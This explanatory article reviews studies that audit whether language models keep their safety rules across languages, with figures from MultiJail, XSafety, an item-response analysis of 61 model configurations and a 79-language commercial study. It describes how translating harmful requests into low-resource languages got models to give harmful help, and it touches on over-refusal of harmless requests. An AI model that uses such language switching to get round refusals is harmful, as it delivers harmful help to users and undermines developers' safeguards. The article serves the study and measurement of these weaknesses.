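# Safety Rules Across Languages: Where AI Models Behave Differently and How This Is Audited

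## What it means to test one set of rules in many languages

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. Companies that develop these models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish statements of what a model should help with, what it should decline, and which takes priority when the two conflict. Some companies call this statement a constitution, and others call it a model spec or a usage policy, but the general term is behaviour specification. Developers write one specification for the whole world, so a rule against helping someone build a bomb applies in Zulu just as it does in English. Whether a model follows the rule in both languages has to be tested, and the first people to test this found that models often failed to.

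Developers first train a model to predict text, much of it from the web, and the model picks up many languages in the process. They then train it to refuse some requests, and *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) describes the usual sequence. People judge sample answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the judges prefer a refusal to a recipe for explosives, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. Staff then try to provoke harmful answers, a practice known as red-teaming, and the developer fixes the weaknesses they find with more training or with filters on inputs and outputs. For an auditor, a refusal is any answer in which the model declines to give the help the user wanted. Training can also cause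 over-refusal, in which the model declines requests that the rules allow.

Models learn from examples, and most of the examples are in English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to safety training, which developers have concentrated on English even though models have already learned many languages by predicting text. Part of the reason is that more text is available in English. English is the language of 49.5% of websites, followed by Spanish with 6.0%, according to the August 2026 figures in W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. The text used to train early models was even more heavily English. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) puts the English share at about 93% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 90% for Meta's LLaMA-2.

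Safety research also focuses mostly on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics venues and found about ten times as much work on English as on Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language. It also examined 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty of the models offered wide language support, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming in several languages.

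### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

Researchers sort languages into resource tiers by how much text is available for training. A common measure is a language's share of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that supplies much of the training text for most models. Deng and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of that archive, medium-resource if it makes up between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. They picked ten languages for each tier, excluding English.

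| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages in Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| High | above 1% | Russian, German, Chinese, Japanese, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Portuguese, Vietnamese |
| Medium | 0.1% to 1% | Indonesian, Swedish, Arabic, Farsi, Korean, Greek, Thai, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Hindi |
| Low | below 0.1% | Bengali, Tamil, Urdu, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu, Gujarati, Burmese, Javanese, Swahili |

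The tiers have little to do with how many people speak a language. Bengali has about 285 million native speakers but was in the lowest tier. Tagalog's share is about 0.010% because the Philippine internet is mostly in English, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark. A language's tier can also change. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) applied the same cut-offs to Common Crawl's November 2024 figures and classed Bengali as medium and Indonesian as high.

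Not everyone uses these cut-offs. Yong, Menghini and Bach rely on an older classification that also counts labelled data, which makes Bengali medium-resource and Hindi and Arabic high-resource. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) lists Arabic, Korean and Thai as high-resource. *BYOL* (2026), a paper on adding languages to existing models, counts words instead of shares and puts only languages with more than 100 billion words in its top tier. *M-GATE* keeps Korean (0.84%) and Arabic (0.65%) in its first tier and puts Czech (1.15%) and Indonesian (1.10%) in its second, on the grounds that every leading developer does dedicated training in Korean and Arabic. This is sensible, since web share is only a stand-in for what a developer trained on. But two papers can then both report a result for "low-resource languages" and mean different languages, so it is safer to compare results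 for named languages.

### Same meaning, same verdict

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model follows its rule on weapons in Swahili. Writing out the right answer to every test case would take someone who knows both the rule and the language well. The usual shortcut is to translate an English request without changing its meaning, give the model both versions and compare the verdicts. If the model refuses one and answers the other, the auditor can tell that at least one verdict is wrong without yet knowing which. Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. They use it when they have no correct answers to check against, because it only compares outputs with each other.

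A model can behave the same way in two languages and still break the rules in both. The cross-lingual gap is the difference in how well a model follows the rules in two languages, on requests with the same meaning. Deng and colleagues tested Vicuna, an open model with no specific safety training, and it gave unsafe answers to 57% of their harmful requests in English and 55% in Italian. The gap is only two percentage points, but Vicuna failed more than half the time in both languages. A model that refused every harmless question in both languages would also be wrong in both and show no gap. Most published audits therefore start from requests that a model plainly ought to refuse, and report the share it helps with in each language, called the unsafe-answer rate.

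Separate rates for each language also don't show whether the same requests fail in each one. In the Deng study, ChatGPT did worst in Bengali, where it gave unsafe answers to 28% of requests. But 45% of requests drew an unsafe answer in at least one language, so some requests that were answered safely in Bengali failed in other languages. The average rate across languages, about 10%, is therefore a poor guide to how many requests get safe answers in every language.

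A mismatch between two languages can also come from the test rather than the model, most obviously from errors in translation. Wang and colleagues ran their requests through Google Translate and paid professional translators $3,000 to proofread the results. The proofreaders changed 15.5% of the translations in the first round and another 3.4% in the second. The effect of such errors on the final figures may be smaller than these percentages suggest. When Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine ones, ChatGPT's average unsafe-answer rate outside English went from 10.19% to 11.15%. However, an average can hide a few badly garbled items, which matter when comparing a single request with its translation.

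Many studies then grade the answers with a model judge, a language model that labels another model's answers as safe or unsafe. The judge's accuracy can vary with the language. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT grade answers after translating them into English, and compared a sample of its labels with those of human annotators. On ChatGPT's own answers, the judge was right 94.8% of the time for English and 85.8% for Russian. Its labels put the safety gap between English and the average of seven other languages at 8.4 percentage points, while the human labels put it at 6.2, so about a quarter of the apparent gap was grading error. On LLaMA-2's answers, the same comparison left the gap unchanged, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for the error.

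The hardest case is when a model answers differently in two languages and both answers are right. Some rules depend on local law, custom or usage, and a faithfully translated request can mean something else in another place. Yong, Ermis and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be a slur for people of Asian descent whom the speaker regards as having adopted Western values. A developer may want its model to treat the word differently in different places. Wang and colleagues, whose requests came mainly from a Chinese collection, deleted items tied to China and asked translators to adjust wording that did not convey the harm in the target culture. Other researchers go further and rewrite the request with local names, laws and customs, which is called transcreation. Deleting local items narrows the test, while rewriting them weakens the claim that the two requests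 mean the same thing.

### Three audits from 2023

Three groups published audits of this kind in close succession in 2023. The models they tested are long out of date, but the audits set the expectation that later studies have tested since.

Yong, Menghini and Bach gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, 520 harmful instructions in English and twelve other languages, and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 gave harmful help on just under 1% of the instructions in English. In the four low-resource languages, the rate was 53% for Zulu, 43% for Scots Gaelic, 29% for Hmong and 16% for Guarani. No medium- or high-resource language went above 15%. People usually quote a figure of 79% from this paper, as does *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field. That figure is easy to misread because it counts an instruction as a failure if GPT-4 gave harmful help in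 any of the four low-resource languages, so it is far higher than the rate for any single language. Counted the same way, the figures are 22% for the four medium-resource languages and 11% for the four high-resource ones.

The low figures for Hmong and Guarani are not reassuring either, because about two thirds of GPT-4's answers in those languages neither helped nor refused. They were nonsense, misread the request, or remarked on which language it was in. An answer that is harmless only because the model did not understand the request gives no evidence that the model has learned the rule. Yong, Menghini and Bach concluded that GPT-4's safety training had carried over poorly to low-resource languages, although the model could produce harmful content in them. They also argued that the weakness had come to affect everyone, since anyone can use translation tools, and they reported it to OpenAI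 before publishing.

Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests, and had native speakers translate it into nine languages, three from each resource tier. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.63% of the requests in English and to 10.19% on average in the other nine languages. For GPT-4 the figures were 0.95% and 5.96%. ChatGPT's rate was 4.3% in high-resource languages, 11.3% in medium-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource languages, while GPT-4's rates were 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%. The researchers concluded that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely as speakers of high-resource ones to encounter harmful content without trying to get around the safety rules.

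GPT-4 did worse in Bengali, Javanese and Swahili than in any of the six higher-resource languages. ChatGPT's higher average for low-resource languages depends heavily on Bengali. Without Bengali, that average drops to about 8%, below the medium tier's. ChatGPT's result for Swahili is level with its result for Vietnamese. Three languages are too few to support a firm conclusion about the whole low-resource tier.

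The GPT-4 results are more convincing because two groups got them separately. Both tested the same version of the model, but they used different requests, and Yong, Menghini and Bach used machine translation while Deng and colleagues used human translators.

| Language | Unsafe-answer rate of GPT-4, Yong and colleagues | Unsafe-answer rate of GPT-4, Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 0.95% |
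| Italian | 0.58% | 2.54% |
| Chinese | 2.69% | 3.49% |
| Arabic | 3.65% | 3.49% |
| Thai | 10.38% | 5.08% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 12.70% |

Thai differs by a factor of two, and the small percentages are based on only a few answers (0.95% of 315 is three requests). The order of the languages is still almost the same, which would be surprising if poor translation caused most of the differences between languages.

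Wang and colleagues built a broader benchmark, XSafety, with 2,800 test items in each of ten widely spoken languages. It covers 14 safety issues, from crime and physical harm to insults and bad advice on mental health. They tested ChatGPT, Google's PaLM-2, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, and all four were less safe on average outside English. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 1.0% of the time in English and 15.9% of the time on average in the other nine languages, with Bengali again the worst at 37.4%. PaLM-2 had a much smaller gap, 10.3% against 18.7%, mainly because it did worse in English.

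XSafety's results for high-resource languages do not fit the other two studies. Yong, Menghini and Bach thought the weakness mainly concerned low-resource languages, but Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 14.7% of the time in German and 13.7% in French. The most likely explanation is XSafety's broader range of test items, many of them less flagrant than a request for help with a crime, though the grading errors described above probably contributed. Wang and colleagues concluded that safety training in English partly carries over to other languages, but that developers still need to do safety work directly in those languages. As evidence of this carryover, they found that telling ChatGPT to think in English before answering cut its unsafe answers by 42% across the four languages they tried.

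A later study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, though GPT models often still did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

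## One prompt set in ten languages, tested on 61 model configurations

Zhang and colleagues got this result with MultiJail, the same set of 315 requests that Deng and colleagues had used to show that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were safest in English. They tested newer models, put each request to them many more times, and used a statistical method from exam research to separate the reasons an answer might be unsafe. They also asked native speakers to check a third of the translations, and found errors in a dataset that other researchers still rely on.

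Deng and colleagues took 15 of the requests from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and the other 300 from a red-teaming collection published by Anthropic. The Anthropic collection contains whole conversations, and they kept only the first sentence of each. The requests cover 18 kinds of harm, including theft, weapons, fraud, self-harm and bullying. The nine translations are in Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Native speakers other than the translators checked a random sample, with a target pass rate of more than 97%. MultiJail is still a standard test set for new safety methods, for example in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026).

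### Collecting and grading 1.9 million answers

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Most were the smaller or faster versions that developers sell cheaply, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. A language model's word choice is partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. The researchers ran most models at four temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3 and counted each model at each temperature as one configuration. Two Anthropic models ran at fewer temperatures, which leaves 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages, for a total of about 1.9 million answers.

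The repeats matter because a model may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. This happened more often in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili than in the high-resource languages, so an auditor learns less from a single try in those three languages.

Temperature settings made much less difference than the choice of model. Two configurations of the same model differed in estimated safety by 0.04 units on average, while different models with nearly the same unsafe-answer rate differed by 0.47. The study is therefore closer to a test of 16 models than of 61, and counting the configurations that show a pattern can overstate the evidence for it.

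GPT-5.2 graded the answers on a scale from 1 (step-by-step help with the harm) to 5 (a clear refusal), with 0 for irrelevant or incoherent answers. Two people then graded 300 of the answers, 30 in each language. They agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether an answer was safe 93.2% and 96.6% of the time. Most answers are safe, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80 for one person and 0.83 for the other.

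Two more model judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded 9,450 of the answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 about 95% of the time. Agreement among the three judges was lowest in Javanese and highest in Korean. With Claude as judge instead of GPT-5.2, the unsafe-answer rate rose from 29% to 33% for one Grok configuration, from 7% to 10% for GPT-4o mini and from 3% to 4% for DeepSeek's model. These models ranked in the same order under both judges, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the exact percentages.

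### The item response model

A model's unsafe-answer rate in Swahili depends on how safely the model answers in general, how hard the requests are to handle safely, how well models handle Swahili overall, and whether particular requests go wrong in Swahili. Item response theory can estimate these effects separately. Psychologists developed it for exams, where a student's score depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* how it carries over to language models, with the models as test-takers, the requests as questions, and safe answers as correct ones.

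The method also helps when most models score near the top. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models gave safe answers to more than 95% of a set of Anthropic red-teaming requests. Two models had similar scores, 0.957 and 0.999, but their estimated safety differed by nearly five units. This difference is informative, but it rests on the few requests that some models still answer unsafely.

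Zhang and colleagues extended the usual exam model with terms for language:

P(safe) = sigmoid(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 0.5, large positive numbers approach 1, and large negative numbers approach 0. The first bracket describes the model and the second describes the request, so a safe answer is more likely than not when the model's safety exceeds the request's difficulty.

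| Term | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | How safe the model is in general | Model |
| δ (delta) | How much safer or less safe the model is in this language | Model and language |
| β (beta) | How hard the request is to answer safely in English | Request |
| γ (gamma) | How much harder requests in general are in this language | Language |
| τ (tau) | How much harder this request is in this language, beyond β and γ | Request and language |
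| α (alpha) | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero for English. Zhang and colleagues call τ the "cross-lingual safety gap", but the cross-lingual gap that auditors usually measure also includes γ and δ.

In a hypothetical example, a fairly safe model (θ = 2) receives a fairly easy request (β = −1), with α = 1 and δ = 0.

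| Case | Model's safety | Request's difficulty | Difference | P(safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Another language, γ = 0.3 | 2 | −0.7 | 2.7 | 0.94 |
| Same language, τ = 1.5 as well | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.77 |

The general difficulty of the language raises the chance of an unsafe answer only from 5% to 6%, while the difficulty specific to this request raises it to 23%. If only a few requests in the set were like this, the average for the language would hardly change, and an auditor looking only at averages would miss them.

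The same τ has a larger effect on a weaker model. With θ = 0, the chance of a safe answer falls from 0.73 in English to 0.31 in the other language, a drop of 42 percentage points compared with 18 for the stronger model. Two models can therefore have very different gaps between languages in their raw rates of safe answers, even if the language makes the request harder by the same amount for both.

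Raw rates and estimated safety give somewhat different rankings. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the 61 configurations both ways, 43% had ranks that differed by ten places or more. Grok models looked worse on the raw average than on the estimate, while GPT and Gemini models looked better.

### Anchor items

γ and τ cannot be separated using the data alone, because different combinations of the two predict exactly the same answers. Suppose every request is 0.5 units harder in Thai than in English. It could be that Thai is harder in general, with γ = 0.5 and every τ at zero, or that γ is zero and each of the 315 requests happens to have a τ of 0.5.

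Exam designers face this problem when they translate a test and want to know whether one group of students is weaker or some questions became harder in translation. They choose anchor items, questions they have reason to think work the same way in both languages. They use the anchors to estimate the overall difference between the groups, then compare every other question against it. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 anchor requests and held their τ close to zero in all nine languages other than English. This fixes γ for each language and lets the model estimate τ for the other 275 requests.

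The weak point is choosing the anchors, the requests that language does not affect, because the researchers had to pick them before they had a scale for measuring the effect. The traditional approach is to remove suspect requests in rounds until only good ones remain, but this removed all of them. The researchers instead ranked the requests by a standard statistic for how differently an item behaves in two groups, then ran simulations to see how often this picks bad anchors. When language made some requests harder and equally many easier, at most about 4% of the chosen anchors were bad, even with half of all requests affected. When language made half of the requests harder and none easier, 60% were bad, which is worse than choosing at random.

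The real data lie between these cases, with 59% of the τ values positive and 41% negative. In simulations built to resemble the real data, 3% to 27% of the anchors were bad, depending on how many requests language affects. But the researchers note that these simulations reuse estimates that already depend on their anchors, so they cannot fully confirm the choice of anchors.

They also refitted the model with each of the other nine languages as the reference. The lists of the 100 requests with the highest τ overlapped far more than chance would produce, but two lists shared only about 55 requests on average. This makes τ a reasonable way for an auditor to find requests that deserve a second look, but not an exact measurement of any one request.

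The model predicts answers well. Zhang and colleagues hid a random fifth of the data and measured how often the model gave a safe answer a higher predicted chance of being safe than an unsafe one. It did so 94% of the time, compared with 89% without τ. When they hid a whole language, the figure was 87.5%. When they hid a whole developer, it was 83%, slightly below the 86% achieved by a simple table of how often each request had failed in each language. So, to a large extent, the same requests fail in the same languages across developers.

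### Models that did worst in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 Grok configurations. The Grok configurations were versions of Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast. Half of them used reasoning, which means the model works through the request in writing before it answers.

| Grok configurations | Unsafe-answer rate in English | Unsafe-answer rate in Bengali |
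|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 22.0% | 12.3% |
| Eight without reasoning | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| Eight with reasoning | 10.0% | 6.8% |

Bengali was Grok's safest language, although it had been the worst for both ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023. Grok's unsafe-answer rates in Swahili (14.7%) and Javanese (15.4%) were also well below its rate in English. Most of the difference comes from the versions without reasoning. Reasoning cut the unsafe-answer rate in English by more than two thirds, which left a much smaller gap, with English still less safe.

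The finding that 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English is robust to the choice of reference language, since the count stayed between 19 and 22 for every choice. The other 39 configurations were least safe in a language other than English. The finding mainly concerns one developer. When the researchers kept only one configuration per model, six of the 16 models did worst in English, and four of those six are presumably the Grok models. Still, the finding shows that models are not always less safe in lower-resource languages, and that auditors cannot assume a low unsafe-answer rate in English.

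Outright incomprehension cannot explain why Grok looks safer in Bengali than in English. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini look for answers in which Grok could not read the language, asked for a translation or replied about something unrelated. It flagged 4% of the answers in Javanese, 2% in Swahili and under 1% in Bengali and English. Excluding these, along with invalid and blocked answers, raised the rate from 12.3% to 12.5% in Bengali and from 22.0% to 22.3% in English. The check would not catch cases in which Grok understands only part of the request and gives an answer too vague to be harmful.

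Microsoft's tests give some support to the finding that Grok's rates are high overall. *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue, reports that this version was less safe than the other models the company had evaluated and offered through the same service. xAI reports much lower rates. In its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the model answers 5% to 7% of harmful requests, and in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the rate rounds to zero with additional safeguards in place. These figures do not contradict the study, because xAI used different requests and Grok 4.1 is not the same model as Grok 4.1 Fast. The 5% to 7% also combines requests in six languages, so it could not reveal a difference between English and the others.

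xAI has since moved on, and Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* lists versions up to Grok 4.7. For one of the newer models the reversal does not appear. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), a benchmark built around government regulations and company policies, scores models from 0 (full compliance with harmful requests) to 1 (refusal). Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 in English and 0.72 across English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese together. That test had no low-resource language, so it cannot show whether Grok 4.3 is still safer in Bengali than in English.

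### Do English-written requests favour English?

MultiJail's requests were originally written in English, and an attack that depends on slang, tone or an American institution may be less effective when translated into Bengali. A model would then look safer in Bengali only because the request had become a weaker test. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark with harms specific to each country, raises the related concern that translated test sets keep the selection of harms from their English source.

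Zhang and colleagues reply that all the models got the same requests. If the requests were simply more effective in English, every developer's models should be less safe in English, but the pattern differs by developer. The 2023 results support this reply, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 were safer on the same English requests than on the translations. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) also found that two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, were much less safe on MultiJail's translations than on its English originals.

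They also found the reversal on XSafety, the benchmark from Wang and colleagues, and this is better evidence than they suggest. They describe XSafety as written in English, but 13 of its 14 test sets came from a Chinese collection, so nearly all of its English requests are translations. If models failed most in whatever language the prompts were originally written in, they should fail most in Chinese on XSafety. The benchmark can confirm the reversal against Bengali and Hindi, but not against Swahili or Javanese, which it doesn't include.

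The replies rule out the simple version of the objection, but the wording of the requests could still affect models differently. A permissive model may give a usable answer to a blunt English request and a vaguer one to a stiff Bengali translation. A strict model already refuses the English request, so a softer translation can only make it more likely to answer. The same translation would then make the permissive model look safer in Bengali and the strict model look less safe. To test this, researchers would need requests that native speakers had written in each language and that were comparable across languages. Zhang and colleagues know of no dataset that fully meets both conditions.

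The paper does not explain what inside the models causes the reversal. It suggests that developers may be aiming for different balances between helpfulness and safety. That could explain why Grok is more permissive overall, but not why it is most permissive in English.

### Errors in MultiJail's translations

Three native speakers, one each for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, compared all 315 translations in their language with the English, for a total of 945 pairs. They rated each translation from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent). Forty translations scored 1 or 2 because they altered or lost the meaning, and another 66 scored 3 because they had noticeable problems. Together, these make up 11% of the pairs. About 96% of the translations scored at least 3, but only 89% scored at least 4, so whether this contradicts the 97% target depends on which score counts as a pass.

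The researchers then checked the requests with the most extreme τ values and found six severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. Four were in Bengali and two in Chinese. In Bengali, a request about starting a car without its owner's key became a question about warming the car up. Another request, about selling drugs to children, became one about selling them medicine. In both languages, a request about drugging someone's drink lost any mention of a drug.

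Mistakes like these make a request look more innocent, so models are more likely to answer it, and the test can count the answer as a safety failure. In Bengali, 57% of the answers to the car request were graded unsafe.

Such errors are too rare to explain most of the differences between languages. Only 40 translations were rated 1 or 2. Their average τ was 0.58, against 0.13 for translations rated 4 or 5. Across the whole dataset, the correlation between τ and automatic measures of translation quality was about −0.10, so translation quality explains about 1% of the variance in τ. The correlation with the native speakers' ratings was −0.01.

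The 1% figure is uncertain because the automatic measures of translation quality agreed only loosely with the native speakers. Average correlations were 0.09 in Chinese, 0.24 in Thai and 0.29 in Bengali, and a poor measure of quality tends to show a weak relationship with anything. Nobody rated the Swahili and Javanese translations by hand, although requests in these two languages most often had problems of their own. τ was larger than the language's general offset for 44% of the non-anchor requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The automatic measures agreed with each other about as well in Swahili and Javanese as in Bengali, but that doesn't show they were accurate.

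A good translation can also fail as a test. The native speakers reviewed 30 pairs with a perfect translation and an extreme τ, and found a cultural mismatch in 12. Some of these prompts mentioned things that mean little outside the United States, such as the FBI or Social Security numbers. In five of the 12, the request sounded less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than in English. The sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues treat culture only as a plausible contributor.

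A single bad item can also distort conclusions about which topics are risky. The researchers report that high τ values cluster more in physical crimes, such as theft and weapons offences, than in abstract harms, such as discrimination. Among the 100 highest values, the average was 4.0 for theft, 2.7 for weapons and 2.2 for discrimination. But the car request accounts for at least seven of the 18 theft entries, including the highest values in the study. Without those seven, the theft average drops to about 2.1, slightly below discrimination. The result for weapons does not depend on that request.

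Mistranslation does not fully explain the high τ values even for the car request. The Thai version is not among the six severe errors, yet its τ of 7.9 is nearly as high as the 8.2 in Bengali. Something about this request seems to carry over poorly into other languages even when the translation is acceptable.

### Requests that were not clearly harmful

The native speakers noticed that some requests seemed harmless even in English, such as one about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate all 315 English requests by their wording alone, and it put 45 (14%) in the two most innocent of five categories. Deng and colleagues had selected the requests as harmful, but most are first sentences cut from longer conversations, and the harm may have come later.

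Refusing these 45 requests may well be over-refusal, but MultiJail counts a refusal as a safe answer, so a model scores better by refusing anything that sounds suspicious. How harmless a request looked did not correlate significantly with τ, so the ambiguity probably does not explain the differences between languages. It matters more for the overall rates and for what θ means.

Zhang and colleagues found that a single underlying trait accounts for most of the variation between models across the 18 kinds of harm, so a model that refuses requests about fraud also tends to refuse requests about violence. This trait may not capture safety as a whole. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared models on eight English safety benchmarks and found that one trait explained only 47% of the variance, while three, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models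 that did well on two of the main tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

The two results are compatible because MultiJail contains only requests that its makers considered harmful, so a high θ may largely measure strictness. Likewise, Grok's lower unsafe-answer rate in Bengali could mean that it recognises harm better in that language or that it refuses more of everything. MultiJail has no deliberately harmless requests with which to tell these explanations apart.

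The choice of models also limits the findings. Zhang and colleagues describe all five families as closed and say they could not afford to test open ones, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues class DeepSeek's models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The sample includes no Llama or Qwen models. The two small models from those families did worse outside English on the same requests, so a sample with more open models might well contain a smaller share of reversals.

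## A wide study of 79 languages and a close study of two in Nigeria

MultiJail covers only three low-resource languages, and thousands of languages have less text online than those three. Researchers can study more of them by translating requests by machine into dozens of languages and having a program grade the answers. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) took this approach and tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Researchers can also choose one or two languages and ask native speakers to read the answers. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models, which it tested in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

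### The company behind the 79-language study

Fernando Migone is vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data (Welo Data, 2026). The company sells multilingual training data and evaluations to AI developers, and its parent company, Welocalize, sells translation. Welo Data announced an earlier version of the study in November 2025, with the data scientist David Harper as lead author. That version also covered ten models and 79 languages, and its white paper has nearly the same title as Migone's paper, so the two probably analyse the same answers.

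For *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), Welo Data took harmful, controversial and safe requests from public test sets, including MultiJail, and translated them with commercial translation systems. People checked a sample of the translations. An automatic grader then labelled about 210,000 answers as safe or unsafe, which works out to roughly 266 requests per model in each language. The company reports that the grader agreed closely with human experts.

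Welo Data sells a remedy for the problem it reports, and its marketing overstates its results. The 2025 article reports that unsafe-answer rates rose four to five times "in some cases", in the two categories of harm that models handled best in English. The company's current evaluations page gives that increase as the result across all the models tested. That cannot be right, because the 2025 article also describes a group of models whose unsafe-answer rates were high in every language and rose by less than six percentage points outside English. Migone's paper is more careful than either page and reports two problems with the study's results.

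### Counting only requests that were safe in English

Migone uses a conditional unsafe-answer rate to separate harm that translation causes from harm that a model would have caused in English anyway. The rate is the share of requests answered safely in English that the same model answers unsafely in translation.

Suppose a model answers 100 requests in English and again in translation, with these results:

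| | Unsafe in translation | Safe in translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe in English | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 100 requests in English and 36 in translation, so the plain gap is 16 percentage points. This is the net change, since 20 answers became unsafe and four became safe. The conditional rate covers only the 80 requests that the model answered safely in English. Of these, 20 got unsafe answers in translation, which gives a rate of 25%.

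Migone's mean conditional rates, which measure the share of requests safe in English that became unsafe in translation, range from 21.9% to 44.4%. These rates are not directly comparable with the gaps in earlier studies, because the same answers can produce a conditional rate of 25% and a plain gap of 16 points.

The conditional rate is useful to someone worried that people will translate requests to get around refusals. It is less useful for finding out which language is safer, because it can never be negative and so, on its own, cannot show that a model does worst in English. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 22 of 100 requests in English and 12 in Bengali, roughly Grok's rates on MultiJail, and that eight requests get unsafe answers in both. Four of the 78 requests that were safe in English became unsafe in Bengali, so the conditional rate is 5%, even though the model's overall unsafe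 rate is ten points lower in Bengali.

Chance can also raise the conditional rate. Suppose a model answers every request safely 80% of the time, whatever the language. If a researcher keeps the requests it answered safely in English and asks them again in English, 20% of the new answers will be unsafe. Real models are usually more consistent than this, but not perfectly so. Researchers therefore need to compare the unsafe rate in translation with the unsafe rate on a second try in English.

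### Language families and broken translations

The risk was concentrated in certain language families, and Migone found broadly the same pattern across models. In the 2025 version of the study, the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in two African language families, Niger-Congo (which includes Yoruba, Swahili and Zulu) and Nilo-Saharan (which includes Luo and Kanuri), than in low-resource Indo-European languages. Austronesian languages, such as Javanese and Tagalog, had smaller gaps.

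Odds differ from percentages. If a model gave unsafe answers to 30% of requests in a low-resource Indo-European language, odds 60% to 90% higher would mean a rate of about 41% to 45%, which is a large difference but well short of double.

A language's family is unlikely to matter in itself. Welo Data tested whether the usual order of subject, verb and object made a difference and found no meaningful effect. The company thinks the pattern follows how much data models have in each language. Consistent with this explanation, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that models' answers deteriorated more in Twi and Hausa than in Swahili. Family would not predict that split, since Twi and Swahili are both Niger-Congo languages and Hausa is not.

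The pattern could also come from the translations. Machine translation systems tend to do worst in languages with little text to learn from, and their output can be degenerate, meaning garbled, repetitive or otherwise broken. Migone reports that the languages that look most dangerous across the models also tend to have the most broken translations, so the data cannot fully separate the two explanations.

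A faulty translation can raise or lower the measured rate of unsafe answers. It can inflate the rate by losing the harmful part of a request, as happened with some of MultiJail's Bengali translations. If the whole request is unreadable, the model may reply with nonsense, which a grader will probably mark as safe.

The differences between models are more convincing. All ten models received the same translations, so a bad translation into one language should affect all of them. But some models did much worse than others in particular languages, and Migone found that this variation remained significant under every control. Translation quality could still play a part if some models handle garbled text better, but translation errors alone seem unlikely to explain the differences.

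### Why nine of ten models changed rank

Migone calculated the conditional rate in three ways, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank between them. The three calculations used the same answers and differed only in how they accounted for safety in English.

For example, a hypothetical model A might answer all 100 requests safely in English but 26 of them unsafely in translation. Model B might answer only 70 safely in English but 16 of those unsafely in translation.

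| Requests counted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All that the model itself answered safely in English | 26 of 100 (26%) | 16 of 70 (23%) |
| Only those that both models answered safely in English | 11 of 70 (16%) | 16 of 70 (23%) |

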